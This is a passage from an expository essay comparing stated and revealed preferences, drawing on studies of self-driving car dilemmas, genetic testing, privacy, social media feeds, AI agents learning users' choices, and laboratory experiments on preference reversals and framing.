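People judged the robot and the repairman about equally. Support fell when the story mentioned engineers, although engineers would also have designed any real robot. The clearest result is the difference of 13.4 percentage points between the share of people who thought the robot should switch the train and the share who thought engineers should program it to do so. Some of the other differences could be due to chance. With about 250 people in each group, the random error in a comparison is about four points, and the 7.8-point gap between the engineers and the repairman on the same question falls just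 short of statistical significance.

Chen and Xie offer two explanations. The first is that a repairman makes one terrible decision under pressure, while an engineer has time to think and turns the sacrifice into a standing policy. The second is that people may object to leaving such a decision to a machine. In their written explanations, 12.4% of those who judged the programmed robot raised this objection, compared with 7.6% of those who judged the robot without its programmers. Neither explanation accounts for all the results, since only 5.6% of those who judged the engineers raised the objection.

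This effect probably explains little of the disagreement between the two studies of self-driving cars, even though Bigman and Gray asked how cars should be programmed. Their forced-choice group saw the same wording about programming and still gave answers like the Moral Machine's, so the option of equal treatment must account for most of the disagreement. The mine train scenario is also about whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save several, which is a different question. Most people in all four groups thought it was acceptable.

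### The dispute over using the data

Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) objected in a letter to *Nature* that the "Moral machine" experiment "is no basis for policymaking". *The Immoral Machine* (2019), a philosophical critique, accuses the project of "breathtakingly reckless assumptions" about what self-driving cars can do and about the nature of morality and law. It rejects the goal of discovering public morality and then programming cars to follow it.

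In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues defended a more modest use of the data. They agreed that experts should make the rules and that the website's results are not enough on their own to decide how to program a car. But experts who know the public's preferences can use them to break a tie, or prepare to explain a decision that goes against them. For instance, the team expects a strong public reaction the first time a self-driving car sacrifices children.

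They also answered the complaint that such accidents almost never happen. A car that leaves more room for a cyclist may have to drive closer to a truck, which shifts a small risk from the cyclist to its own passenger. Over millions of journeys, these shifts change how many passengers and cyclists die. Suppose ordinary cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One program for self-driving cars would reduce this to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and another to 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both cause 20 deaths, and somebody has to choose between them. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the Moral Machine does not solve this problem. This is because its users knew exactly who would die, while an engineer chooses between small risks to strangers.

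The two sides are therefore closer than the letter's title suggests. But even the modest use requires data that predict how the public will react. An official who looked only at the Moral Machine would expect outrage at a car that ignored age, while one who looked only at Bigman and Gray's survey would expect most people to support it. Neither study shows how people would feel after a real crash, and Awad and colleagues note that preferences may change once there are identifiable victims.

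In *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, Furey and Hill (2020) worried that the Moral Machine project makes people less likely to accept self-driving cars. Awad and colleagues say they tested whether seeing the project's dilemmas worsened people's attitudes to the cars and found no evidence that it did.

### A car for other people

Users of the Moral Machine were not choosing a car for themselves, but three members of its team had already studied that choice in six online surveys in 2015. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff reported that participants approved of cars that would sacrifice their own passengers to save more lives, and wanted other people to buy them. But they would rather own a car that always protected its passengers. They also opposed a law requiring cars to sacrifice passengers in this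 way, and said such a law would make them less willing to buy a self-driving car.

Shariff told Motherboard, a technology news site, that people recognised the moral thing to do but did not want to pay for a car that might sacrifice them. These preferences are consistent, because each person is safest if other people's cars minimise deaths, which protects her as a pedestrian, and her own car protects her as a passenger. But if everyone reasons this way, nobody buys a car that minimises deaths.

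A law requiring self-driving cars to minimise deaths could lead to more deaths, even if it made each car safer, by discouraging people from buying them. Suppose the cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year by avoiding human error, and the law would prevent 10 more if sales stayed the same. If the law deterred 2% of buyers, the cars would prevent only 98% of 1,010 deaths, or about 990, which is ten fewer than without the law.

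The surveys don't show how many buyers a rule would actually put off, because the purchases in them were also hypothetical. Participants had just read about a car killing its passenger, which most people don't think about when shopping for a car. The surveys are therefore weaker evidence about future sales than about the difference between what people want as citizens and what they want as customers.

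### Wanting a treatment and wanting it regulated

A similar difference appears in a recent survey on human enhancement, the use of technology to improve the body or mind. In *Human Enhancement Technologies*, Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,556 American adults in October 2025. Each person read about one imaginary treatment instead of comparing two, but the researchers varied its features at random, so they could estimate each feature's effect much as in the Moral Machine.

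The treatment was meant to improve the skin, resistance to lung infections, or memory and concentration. It was an implant, a genetic change limited to the patient, or one that the patient's children would inherit. It was described as either restoring normal abilities or raising them above normal. It always had a 1% risk of side effects, either mild and temporary or severe and lasting.

Overall, 53% said they would have the treatment. Participants also rated how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it, from 0 (no regulation) to 10 (a ban), and how much it concerned them ethically. The table shows how some of the features changed the average answers.

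| Change in the description | Would have it (percentage points) | Desired regulation (0–10) | Ethical concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung health instead of skin | +10.4 | +0.16 | +0.07 |
| Memory and concentration instead of skin | +5.2 | −1.05 | +0.53 |
| Inherited genetic change instead of implant | +3.2 | +0.15 | +0.32 |
| Above normal instead of restoring normal | −5.5 | +0.16 | +0.24 |
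| Severe side effects instead of mild | −5.2 | +0.22 | +0.25 |

Inherited genetic changes made the treatment slightly more popular, but they also made people more worried about it. They may also have made people keener on regulation, although that effect is small enough to be due to chance. A company that looked only at demand would miss the worry and conclude that people were comfortable with inherited changes.

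Across the whole sample too, many people who would have the treatment also wanted it strictly controlled. About 44% wanted it to be legal but under strict control, 32% wanted moderate regulation, and only 3% wanted none. Someone who plans to have an implant has good reason to want trials first, and the questionnaire described strict control as clinical trials, ethical oversight and long-term monitoring, which is roughly what Americans expect for any new medical treatment.

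People who refused the treatment did not necessarily want to stop others from having it. In the versions about lung health and memory, anyone who said no could name the benefit that would change their mind, up to ten more years of healthy life or a doubled salary, or they could tick a box saying that no benefit would. About 28% of the people asked about these treatments ticked the box, but only about 13% of those who ticked it wanted a ban. Describing the treatment as going beyond normal abilities increased the share who ticked the box by 8.2 percentage points, while severe side effects increased it by 3.5.

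Immordino and colleagues take this as a sign that many of these people were applying a moral principle that no benefit could outweigh. The respondents' written explanations partly support this, since 26% mentioned moral limits, human nature or religion, more than five times the rate among people who accepted. But 18% mentioned safety. Ticking a box is also an easy way to end a series of odd questions, and some of these people might reconsider if a real employer offered to double their salary.

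Treatments for memory and concentration raised the most ethical concern of any feature in the study, yet people wanted much less regulation of them than of skin treatments. People who read about memory and concentration treatments were more likely than those who read about skin treatments to say that it would be unfair if only those who could pay benefited. They were also less willing to tax users and more willing to subsidise them. They seem to have worried that others would get ahead at work by using treatments they could not afford themselves, which stricter safety rules would not prevent. An official who knew only that the public was concerned might have proposed restrictions, when many people wanted help with the cost.

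About 35% of respondents had never heard of enhancement technologies, and another 36% had heard of them but knew little. Their answers are first reactions to a short description, and may change when they see prices and advertisements for real treatments and have neighbours who have tried them.

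## What behaviour shows, and how it compares with what people said

Most survey questions about oil spills, illness and self-driving cars involve imaginary choices, and many economists would rather watch what people do when the choice is real. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed a way to study demand without making claims about shoppers' minds. If a shopper chooses x when she could have had y, her choice reveals that she prefers x.

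For this to mean anything, her choices have to fit together. Samuelson's condition, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that someone who chooses x when y is available never chooses y when x is available. Suppose a shopper buys basket x at prices p, and a different basket y at prices q. Writing p·x for the cost of x at prices p, the axiom requires that

if p·x ≥ p·y, then q·x > q·y

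In other words, if she could have afforded y when she bought x, then x must have been too expensive when she bought y.

A shopper violates the axiom if she buys two coffees and four teas one week, when coffee costs £1 and tea costs £2, and four coffees and two teas the next week, when the prices are reversed. She spends £10 each time, though she could have bought the other basket for £8. She may take a high price as a sign of quality, or she may have had guests who drink coffee in the second week. An economist who accepts enough such excuses can reconcile any purchases with the axiom, so it is informative only if the economist decides in advance what counts as the same option and how long tastes stay fixed.

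### Options, beliefs and mistakes

The economist Amartya Sen imagined a polite guest who takes nothing when one apple is left in the bowl, but takes an apple when there are two. His choices are consistent, because he likes apples but dislikes taking the last one. An observer who doesn't know about his manners would treat taking the last apple and taking one of two as the same option, and conclude that he prefers nothing to an apple and also an apple to nothing.

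Choices also depend on beliefs. The philosopher Daniel Hausman (not the economist Jerry Hausman) gives the example of Romeo, who drank poison instead of running away with Juliet because he thought she was dead, not because he preferred death to a life with her. Similarly, a parent may refuse newborn sequencing because they don't want the information, or because they wrongly believe that insurers will see it.

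People make mistakes too, and these are the hardest to allow for. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) studied the problem in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, a paper for researchers who want AI systems to learn people's goals by observing them. They treat behaviour as the product of two unknowns:

behaviour = planning method applied to goals

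A chess player who loses her queen may have wanted to win and blundered, or wanted to lose and played well. Any behaviour fits both a perfect planner with one set of goals and a planner with the opposite goals who gets everything backwards. More observations don't help, because both explanations predict the same moves. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't reliably rule out the second either, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that such explanations can be about as simple as the sensible ones. An observer therefore has to assume something about when people make mistakes. The obvious way to check that assumption is to ask the player whether she meant to lose her queen, which means relying on what people say.

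### What dangerous jobs pay

Governments use revealed preferences to decide how much to spend on safer roads and cleaner air. The usual measure is the value of a statistical life, which analysts often infer from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs:

value of a statistical life = extra pay / extra risk of death

Suppose a roofer earns $1,000 a year more than a similar worker on the ground and has an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying at work each year. Among 10,000 such roofers, the extra pay totals $10 million a year and the extra risk leads to an average of one death a year, which gives a value of $10 million per death. This figure adds up what many people accept for small risks, and doesn't mean that any of them agreed to die for $10 million.

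The US Department of Transportation valued a death prevented in 2023 at $13.2 million. At that value, a crash barrier that costs $30 million and prevents three deaths is worth building.

This simple calculation requires the same assumptions about options, beliefs and mistakes. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, point out that dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in ways that researchers can't observe, that the people who take them are not typical, and that people are bad at judging small changes in risk. If $400 of the roofer's extra pay is for working in the rain, the value falls to $6 million. If roofers think the risk is only 1 in 20,000, the value implied by that belief is $20 million. Someone who badly needs work may also accept a risk for very little because money is worth more to the poor, not because they care less about living.

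Surveys give lower figures than studies of wages. Ikuho Kochi, Bryan Hubbell and Randall Kramer (2006) pooled earlier estimates and found an average of $9.6 million in wage studies and $2.8 million in contingent valuation studies. This is the reverse of the usual hypothetical bias, in which people say they would pay more than they actually do. Britain's figure for road safety, which is based on surveys, is roughly £2 million. It is lower than the American figure partly because Americans have higher incomes and partly because the methods differ. The choice of method can therefore determine whether a barrier is judged worth building.

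Abdel Haq and colleagues tried to avoid using wages and probabilities. They gave American adults pairs of short biographies, varied the person's income and age at death at random, and asked which life each respondent would prefer. The analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. The researchers also gave the pairs to GPT-5.4, an AI model from OpenAI, and its choices predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The model's valuations of a longer life and of hardship at work were within 50% of those from the human answers. That is impressive for a model that had not seen the results, but a regulator could hardly use a method that might give $5 million or $15 million when the human answers give $10 million. The method avoids the problems with wages, but the human answers are still stated preferences, and the choices had no real consequences for the respondents.

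### Wanting to know about Huntington's disease

Genetic testing allows a more direct comparison between words and behaviour, because researchers asked people about some tests before those tests existed. Huntington's disease is a fatal, incurable brain disease that usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. Before a predictive test became available, between 57% and 84% of people at risk told researchers they were interested in one.

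Far fewer people took the test for Huntington's disease than had said they would. Baig, Strong and colleagues (2016), in *22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease*, estimated that 17.4% of people in the UK at 50% risk had the test between 1994 and 2014. They divided about 8,400 tests by the roughly 48,000 people who were eligible at some point in those years. No register of these people exists, so the team estimated their number from the disease's prevalence and the finding that there are about 4.2 people at 50% risk for every patient. The same group had earlier reported an uptake of 18% after only four years of testing, because it had assumed a lower prevalence and had not counted people who became eligible later.

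Some of the untested 83% never made a choice. Baig and colleagues note that many people may not know that a relative has the disease, and others may be unable to travel or take time off work. Samuelson's rule applies only when the other option is available, so the uptake figure is not evidence of what these people prefer.

A clinic in Bochum, Germany, provides a better comparison, since everyone who goes there knows about the test. *Prospective Evaluation of Predictive DNA Testing for Huntington's Disease* (Ibisler, Ocklenburg and colleagues, 2017) followed 69 people who came for counselling between 2010 and 2012. At first 53 of them (76.8%) wanted the test, 12 were undecided and 4 did not want it. In the end 42 (60.9%) chose to have it, of whom 39 had wanted it at first and three had been undecided. Arning, Witt and colleagues found that 663 people requested the test at the same centre from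 1993 to 2009, and 333 went through with it.

People who ask for the Huntington's test in Bochum see a geneticist at least three times and a psychiatrist or psychologist once, and they wait at least four weeks before giving blood. Some of those who dropped out may have found this tiresome, but others had probably thought harder about what a bad result would mean. Their decision to decline may be closer to an articulated value than their original wish to be tested. *Why Adults at Risk for Huntington's Disease Choose Not to Learn* (Georgetown University Medical Center, 2019) describes a study of 733 people who had chosen not to find out. Their two main reasons were that no effective treatment exists and that they could never unlearn the result. A good treatment would remove the first reason, and many more people could then choose to be tested even if their values stayed the same.

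The four people in Bochum who said no and kept to that answer fit a wider pattern. *Protocol for stage 2 of the GaP study*, a plan for a survey about testing for another inherited disease, cites earlier research on Huntington's in which many people who intended to take the test did not, but nobody took it without having intended to. If this held for other tests, a planner could treat the share of people who say yes as an upper limit on uptake. The rule is sensible for a test that requires effort, since people who don't want it can avoid it by doing nothing.

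### Down's syndrome before and after a diagnosis

Surveys about Down's syndrome seem to err in the opposite direction. Under 45% of pregnant women surveyed said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis, but more than 90% of those who receive one do so. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) cite this gap in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* to show that stated preferences can conflict with revealed ones.

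But the survey figure covers pregnant women in general, while the other covers only those who accepted screening and then a diagnostic test. Women who would continue the pregnancy in any case have less reason to have an invasive test, which carries a small risk of miscarriage. For example, among 1,000 women with affected pregnancies, 450 might say they would end the pregnancy and 550 that they would continue. If all 450 have the diagnostic test but only 50 of the others do, then 450 of the 500 women who receive a diagnosis, or 90%, will end the pregnancy, even though every woman did what she said she would.

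Real figures suggest that selection on this scale is possible. Thomas (2016), in *Decision-Making by Expectant Parents*, describes a study in eight NHS hospitals where 76% of pregnant women accepted screening for Down's syndrome. Before the study, 54% of those with a higher-risk result had an invasive test. If women with affected pregnancies behaved the same way, about 41% of them would get a diagnosis. Even if nine in ten of those diagnosed ended the pregnancy, that would be 37% of all women with affected pregnancies, which is less than the surveys predict. This calculation is rough, because a very high risk result probably persuades more women to have the test, and because some women who refuse it for fear of miscarriage would have ended the pregnancy if they had known.

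The same hospitals then introduced a safer blood test, which gave women who would not end a pregnancy more reason to take part. Of the 42 women diagnosed after having the blood test first, 13 (31%) continued the pregnancy, compared with two of the 29 (7%) who went straight to an invasive test. The numbers are small, but the difference is what one would expect if women's existing intentions influenced which tests they took.

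Both of the original figures also vary a good deal. In a Canadian survey, *The value of non-invasive prenatal testing*, 52.9% of pregnant women said they would consider ending the pregnancy. *Evaluating pregnancy termination rates for fetal chromosome and single gene disorders* (Herman, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2025) reports that 86 of 108 women (79.6%) at a New Jersey hospital centre ended the pregnancy after a diagnosis between 2012 and 2023. Choi, van Riper and Thoyre (2012), in *Decision Making Following a Prenatal Diagnosis of Down Syndrome*, reviewed 11 studies and found that the share rose steadily as the question became less remote. Between 23% and 33% of prospective parents in the general population said they would end the pregnancy, as did 46% to 86% of pregnant women at increased risk, while 89% to 97% of women with a diagnosis ended it. Some women surely do change their minds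 when the diagnosis is real, but comparing totals for different groups can't establish how many. That would require asking the same women before and after a diagnosis.

### Genetically modified food

In a 2001 Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, 71% of people said they did not want genetically modified food. Yet sales of some products had not fallen when their labels began to mention genetically modified ingredients. It looked as though the objections Europeans expressed in polls did not affect what they bought.

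Charles Noussair, Stéphane Robin and Bernard Ruffieux tested this in France with real food and real money. *Do Consumers Not Care about Biotech Foods or Do They Just Not Read the Labels?* (2002) reports that most shoppers had not noticed the wording on the label. People offered less once the researchers made the information conspicuous. The sales figures therefore reflected choices between products that shoppers mistakenly believed were the same.

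Their next experiment, *Do Consumers Really Refuse to Buy Genetically Modified Food?* (2004), asked a broad sample of French consumers for the highest price they would pay for similar products with and without modified ingredients. The rules made it costly to name a false price. 35% of participants would not buy a modified product at any price, 42% would buy it if it was cheap enough, and 23% were indifferent or preferred it.

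Noussair and colleagues contrast this with the overwhelming opposition in polls, and almost two-thirds of participants would indeed buy the food at some price. But the 35% who refused and the 42% who wanted a discount add up to 77% who thought the modified product was worth less. That is close to the 71% in the poll, although the two samples came from different populations. The poll was about right on how many people disliked the food, but it didn't measure how much they disliked it. A government considering a ban needs to know how much, because a ban helps people who would never buy the food and takes a bargain away from those who would buy it at a discount. Labels that people actually read could serve both groups.

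Here, unlike with the Huntington's test, many people who said no would later have said yes. Food is cheap, the consequences seem small, and a lower price gives people a reason to change their minds.

### The privacy paradox

People often say they care a great deal about privacy and then give away their personal data for almost nothing, which researchers call the privacy paradox. In an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker (2017) offered some students a free pizza for their friends' email addresses. The offer made students, including those who had said they cared about privacy, much more willing to hand over the addresses. One could object that the students were giving up their friends' privacy rather than their own.

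In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021), the American legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that people who give away personal data may still value privacy. Surveys measure how much people value privacy in general, while their behaviour reflects a decision about a particular risk in a particular setting. Suppose a woman would consider a leak of her data as bad as losing £10,000, and thinks that giving a shop her email address adds a 1 in 5,000 chance of one. The expected cost is £2, so it makes sense for her to give the address in return for a £5 discount. She may still be right to want strict data laws, because she will face hundreds of such offers and cannot check what each company does with her data.

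Solove also argues that the behaviour is too easily distorted to serve as a measure of value. Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein (2013) gave shoppers either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 card linked to their name, then let them swap. Of those given the anonymous card, 52% kept it, but only 10% of those given the $12 card swapped. Both groups faced the same choice between $2 and anonymity, yet their behaviour implies that either half of shoppers or a tenth value anonymity at more than $2, depending on which card they started with.

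Solove is right that when people give up data for little in return, this doesn't show that privacy is worthless to them. But his argument gives less support to the polls. If people's general concern about privacy has so little to do with their decisions, a poll in which most people are worried doesn't show which rules they would accept if those rules made free services worse or more expensive. Solove would rather regulate how companies collect and use data than give users more choices to make, and neither the polls nor the pizza study is strong evidence against that.

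### Feeds that follow clicks

Social media companies rank posts largely by engagement, meaning the clicks, replies and shares they expect from each user. In effect, they treat each click as a revealed preference. Smitha Milli and colleagues tested how well this works in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). In early 2023 they asked about 800 Twitter users to judge posts the platform's algorithm had chosen for them, along with the posts they would have seen if Twitter had shown the most recent ones from accounts they followed.

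Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, so clicks are some evidence of what people want. But users did not prefer the political posts it chose, and said that these made them feel worse about their political opponents. Of those posts, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of political posts in the chronological feed, and 46% attacked the other political side, compared with 38%.

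A click may show only that a post was hard to ignore, just as drivers slow down to look at an accident without wanting more accidents. It also takes half a second, which leaves little time for a person's considered views to influence it. When the researchers ranked posts by what users said they wanted, the feed became less angry and hostile, but it may also have shown people less from the other side. That is a drawback only if people ought to see views they would rather avoid, which can't be determined from clicks or ratings.

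### Products people would pay to get rid of

Even a careful and well-informed choice can be misleading if the option people want most is not available. Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues studied this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, in which more than 1,000 American college students made choices with real money. On average, TikTok users wanted $59 to leave the platform for four weeks while everyone else stayed. Economists would normally treat that amount as the value users get from TikTok.

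The researchers then asked users about a plan in which the other students at their university would leave too. Instead of asking for compensation, users would have paid an average of $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. Instagram users wanted an average of $47 to leave alone, but would have paid $10 to have everyone leave. Students who did not use the platforms would have paid even more for others to leave.

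The users' preferences are consistent. They prefer being on TikTok with their friends to being the only one off it, but they would most like nobody to be on it. Their daily behaviour shows only the first preference, because no user can take everyone else off TikTok. Buyers who want everyone else's self-driving car to minimise deaths are in a similar position. For such products, high usage is weak evidence of benefit, and a regulator can learn more by asking people about a situation that doesn't exist than from any record of purchases. However, the $28 is an average for students over four weeks. Some of them would be worse off under the plan, and people might feel differently about a permanent ban.

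### Showing an AI agent what to do

People who let AI agents book their travel or manage their money can either describe what they want or let the agent learn from their past choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two approaches in an experiment with 267 American adults.

Each participant first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as a guaranteed $30 or an 80% chance of $45. With those choices in front of them, they then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. One copy of the AI model Claude received only the 13 choices, and another received only the instructions. Finally, the participants chose from 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would compare their answers with the agents'. Their choices and instructions all affected how much money they could win.

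The agent given the choices matched 74% of the participants' new decisions, and the agent given the instructions matched 71%. An agent given no information about the participant still matched 65%, because some of the lotteries were plainly better than others. Two choices from the harder questions were enough to equal the instructions. Two choices from the easy questions raised the match to only 68%, since nearly everyone answers those questions the same way.

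The participants seem to have had trouble putting their preferences into words. When Claude wrote instructions based on a participant's 13 choices, an agent following them matched 73% of the new decisions. Claude's instructions were about six times as long as the participants'. Claude also mentioned expected value much more often, while the participants wrote about the highest prize or the best chance.

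Choices had the largest advantage for people whose decisions did not fit standard theory. Someone might take a certain $30 over an 80% chance of $45, but prefer a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. The probabilities in the second pair are a quarter of those in the first, so a person who weighs prizes strictly by their probability should choose the same prize both times. Many people don't, perhaps because certainty has a special appeal. Most of them hold this value tacitly and are unlikely to mention it in their instructions. Among participants who never showed such patterns, the two agents did about equally well.

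A three-point advantage is less than half a question out of 13, and the comparison favours choices over instructions in two ways. The old and new lotteries were very similar, whereas instructions should be most useful when an agent faces something new. More importantly, the test treats what people did as the right answer. If a participant wrote that she wanted to stop gambling on long shots and then gambled on one, the agent that followed her instructions was marked wrong. This may not matter much for lotteries, but a person who asks an agent to help her save money does not want it to copy her spending.

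People could not reliably tell which agent would serve them better. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not clearly better than chance. Developers therefore cannot leave the decision to users alone. They also have to decide what an agent should do when a user's written instructions conflict with their habits. In Ellis and Huang's tests, Claude followed the written instructions in 67% of such conflicts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 49%. Few users would guess that their choice of model also affects how much weight their instructions get.

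### Using both kinds of evidence

Economists who study transport have combined surveys with data on real purchases for decades. Real purchases show what people will pay for, but the cars with the longest range also tend to have the highest prices, and there is no purchase data for cars that don't exist yet. A survey can vary range and price separately. David Brownstone, David Bunch and Kenneth Train (2000) used both kinds of data to study Californian households' preferences among petrol, electric and other cars. They needed the survey for features that were not yet on sale, but it produced implausible forecasts on its own, and they needed real purchases to make the forecasts realistic. The combined model assumes that people give a feature the same weight in a survey as in a real purchase and that only the amount of random error differs. Hypothetical bias calls the assumption of equal weights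 into question.

A different approach sorts people by their answers and then uses their behaviour to measure the effect. Romuald Méango, Marc Henry and Ismaël Mourifié (2025) develop the statistics for this in *Combining Stated and Revealed Preferences*. To study dangerous jobs, for example, researchers could ask workers to choose between imaginary jobs and use the answers to identify those who don't mind risk. They could then compare the actual pay of roofers and ground workers who had given similar answers. The answers don't have to be accurate in dollars, as long as they rank the workers in roughly the right order.

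Savulescu and colleagues suggest measuring the gap between what people say and what they do in a small study, then using it to correct a large survey. This could go wrong in their own example. An official might see 45% in the survey and 90% in the clinics, and double the survey figure for all pregnant women, including the many who had declined the tests because they would continue the pregnancy whatever the result. The correction is safe only if the small study follows the same kind of people as the survey, and preferably the same individuals.

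## Laboratory experiments on whether questions create the preferences they record

Economists who combine surveys with records of behaviour assume that both reflect the same underlying preference. Around 1970, psychologists found that people could contradict themselves about two simple bets within an hour or so. Many psychologists now think that people often form a preference while answering a question instead of retrieving it from memory, and call this a constructed preference. If people's preferences about new technologies are mostly constructed, the form of a question partly determines the answer, and there may be no truer figure that a more careful survey could measure.

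### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

A safe bet offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. A long shot offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost the same, at $3.95 and $3.94 per play.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students six pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot, and asked which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later the students saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They had chosen the safe bet about half the time, but 127 students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83% of the students never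 made it.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think the students reversed because pricing and choosing are different mental tasks. Someone pricing the long shot starts from the $16 prize and lowers it to allow for the poor odds, but not by enough. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and can compare the odds directly. The students' prices for long shots averaged $3.56 more than the bets' average winnings, while their prices for safe bets averaged 7 cents less.

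Careless slips can't explain the pattern. Suppose each student truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, and sometimes slips when choosing or pricing. Let a be the share of answers that favour the safe bet both times (8.5%) and d the share that favour the long shot both times (45.9%). Let b be the share that choose the safe bet but price the long shot higher (42.5%), and c the share that do the opposite (3.1%). Then

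p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / (a + d − b − c)

The right-hand side is about 0.29, but p(1 − p) can't be more than 0.25. So no rate of slips fits the data, at least if people are equally likely to slip in both directions.

In a further experiment, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel after long instructions and several chances to reconsider. Eleven still made the predicted reversal at least once. Lichtenstein and Slovic report that one had three times chosen a bet with 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points over one with 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600. Yet he finally priced the long shot at 550 points and the safe bet at 400. If he acted on those answers, he would buy the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and sell that for 400, losing 150 points each time. The experimenters explained the inconsistency to all eleven. Six changed an answer after a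 little persuasion, and three only after hearing how they could lose points this way. The other two insisted that their answers reflected their true feelings.

Economists were suspicious of the psychologists' work, and David Grether and Charles Plott designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to discredit it as it applied to economics. They listed 13 possible explanations, including low stakes, confusion, and students suspecting a trick because the experimenters were psychologists. The reversals still occurred, following 56% of choices of the safe bet when the bets were imaginary and 70% when they were real. As a share of all choices, however, reversals stayed at about a quarter, because students chose the safe bet less often when they played for money. The increase from 56% to 70%, which people often cite as evidence that money made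 the inconsistency worse, therefore doesn't show that it did.

Practice reduces preference reversals more than financial incentives do. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Cox and Grether had people set their prices in repeated auctions. The reversals appeared in the first round. After five rounds, people's prices mostly agreed with their choices, but few people get that much practice at pricing a coastline or a genome test.

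### Describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss

In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that a small change in a question's wording can reverse the majority's choice even when the facts stay the same. They asked students to imagine that a disease was expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. Another offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% chose the certain programme. Other students read that 400 people would die under the certain programme, and only 22% chose it.

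Later experiments have replicated this result. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* repeated 13 psychological experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples. It confirmed ten of them, including this one, although this effect was about half as large as in the original. FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists four attempts, all successful.

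The meaning of this result is less certain, because "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, whereas the description of the gamble covers both outcomes. Someone might reasonably take the first statement to mean that at least 200 will be saved, in which case the two versions of the question no longer describe the same facts. Michael DeKay tested this explanation with 1,697 Americans, of whom 477 chose between fully described options, according to FORRT's *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*. His paper *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* reports that framing still made a difference, but that its size and even its direction depended on how complete the descriptions were. So part of the framing effect is probably a sensible response to missing information, and a survey designer can remove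 that part by stating both how many people live and how many die.

Moral judgments are also sensitive to framing. McDonald (2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants in which researchers described the same moral choice in positive or negative terms. The average effect was half a standard deviation, which would put the middle person in one group at about the 69th percentile of the other. McDonald also found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished, which would make the average too high.

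### Prices that follow an arbitrary number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), showed 55 business students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology six products. The students wrote down whether they would buy each one for the dollar amount formed by the last two digits of their social security number. They then gave the highest price they would pay for each, knowing that they might have to buy one. The table shows the average prices given by the fifth of students with the lowest numbers and the fifth with the highest.

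| Product | Lowest numbers | Highest numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

The students with high numbers offered about three times as much. But each group valued the keyboard more than the trackball, and the rare wine about a third more than the average one. More than 95% of individual students also ranked the two computer accessories and the two wines in that order. They seemed to know which product they preferred without knowing what either was worth to them. Ariely and colleagues suggest that someone who has agreed to pay $25 for the average wine remembers that price and offers more for the rare wine, so the later answers look sensible even though the first was arbitrary.

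In another experiment, 132 people listened to an unpleasant 30-second sound. Some then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. When they later named their own price for hearing it, the 10-cent group wanted 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group 60 cents.

An arbitrary question can even influence whether people treat something as a benefit or a burden. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, the same researchers asked some students whether they would pay $2 to hear their professor read poetry, and others whether they would attend if paid $2. All the students then learned the reading would be free. Of those asked about paying, 35% wanted to come, compared with 8% of those asked about being paid.

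If people behave like this in surveys, orderly answers are weaker evidence than they seem. A respondent who offers more for a large nature reserve than for a small one may simply be keeping her second answer consistent with her first. This problem can affect any survey that asks each person about several goods, but the Californian survey on DDT avoids it because each person heard about only one programme.

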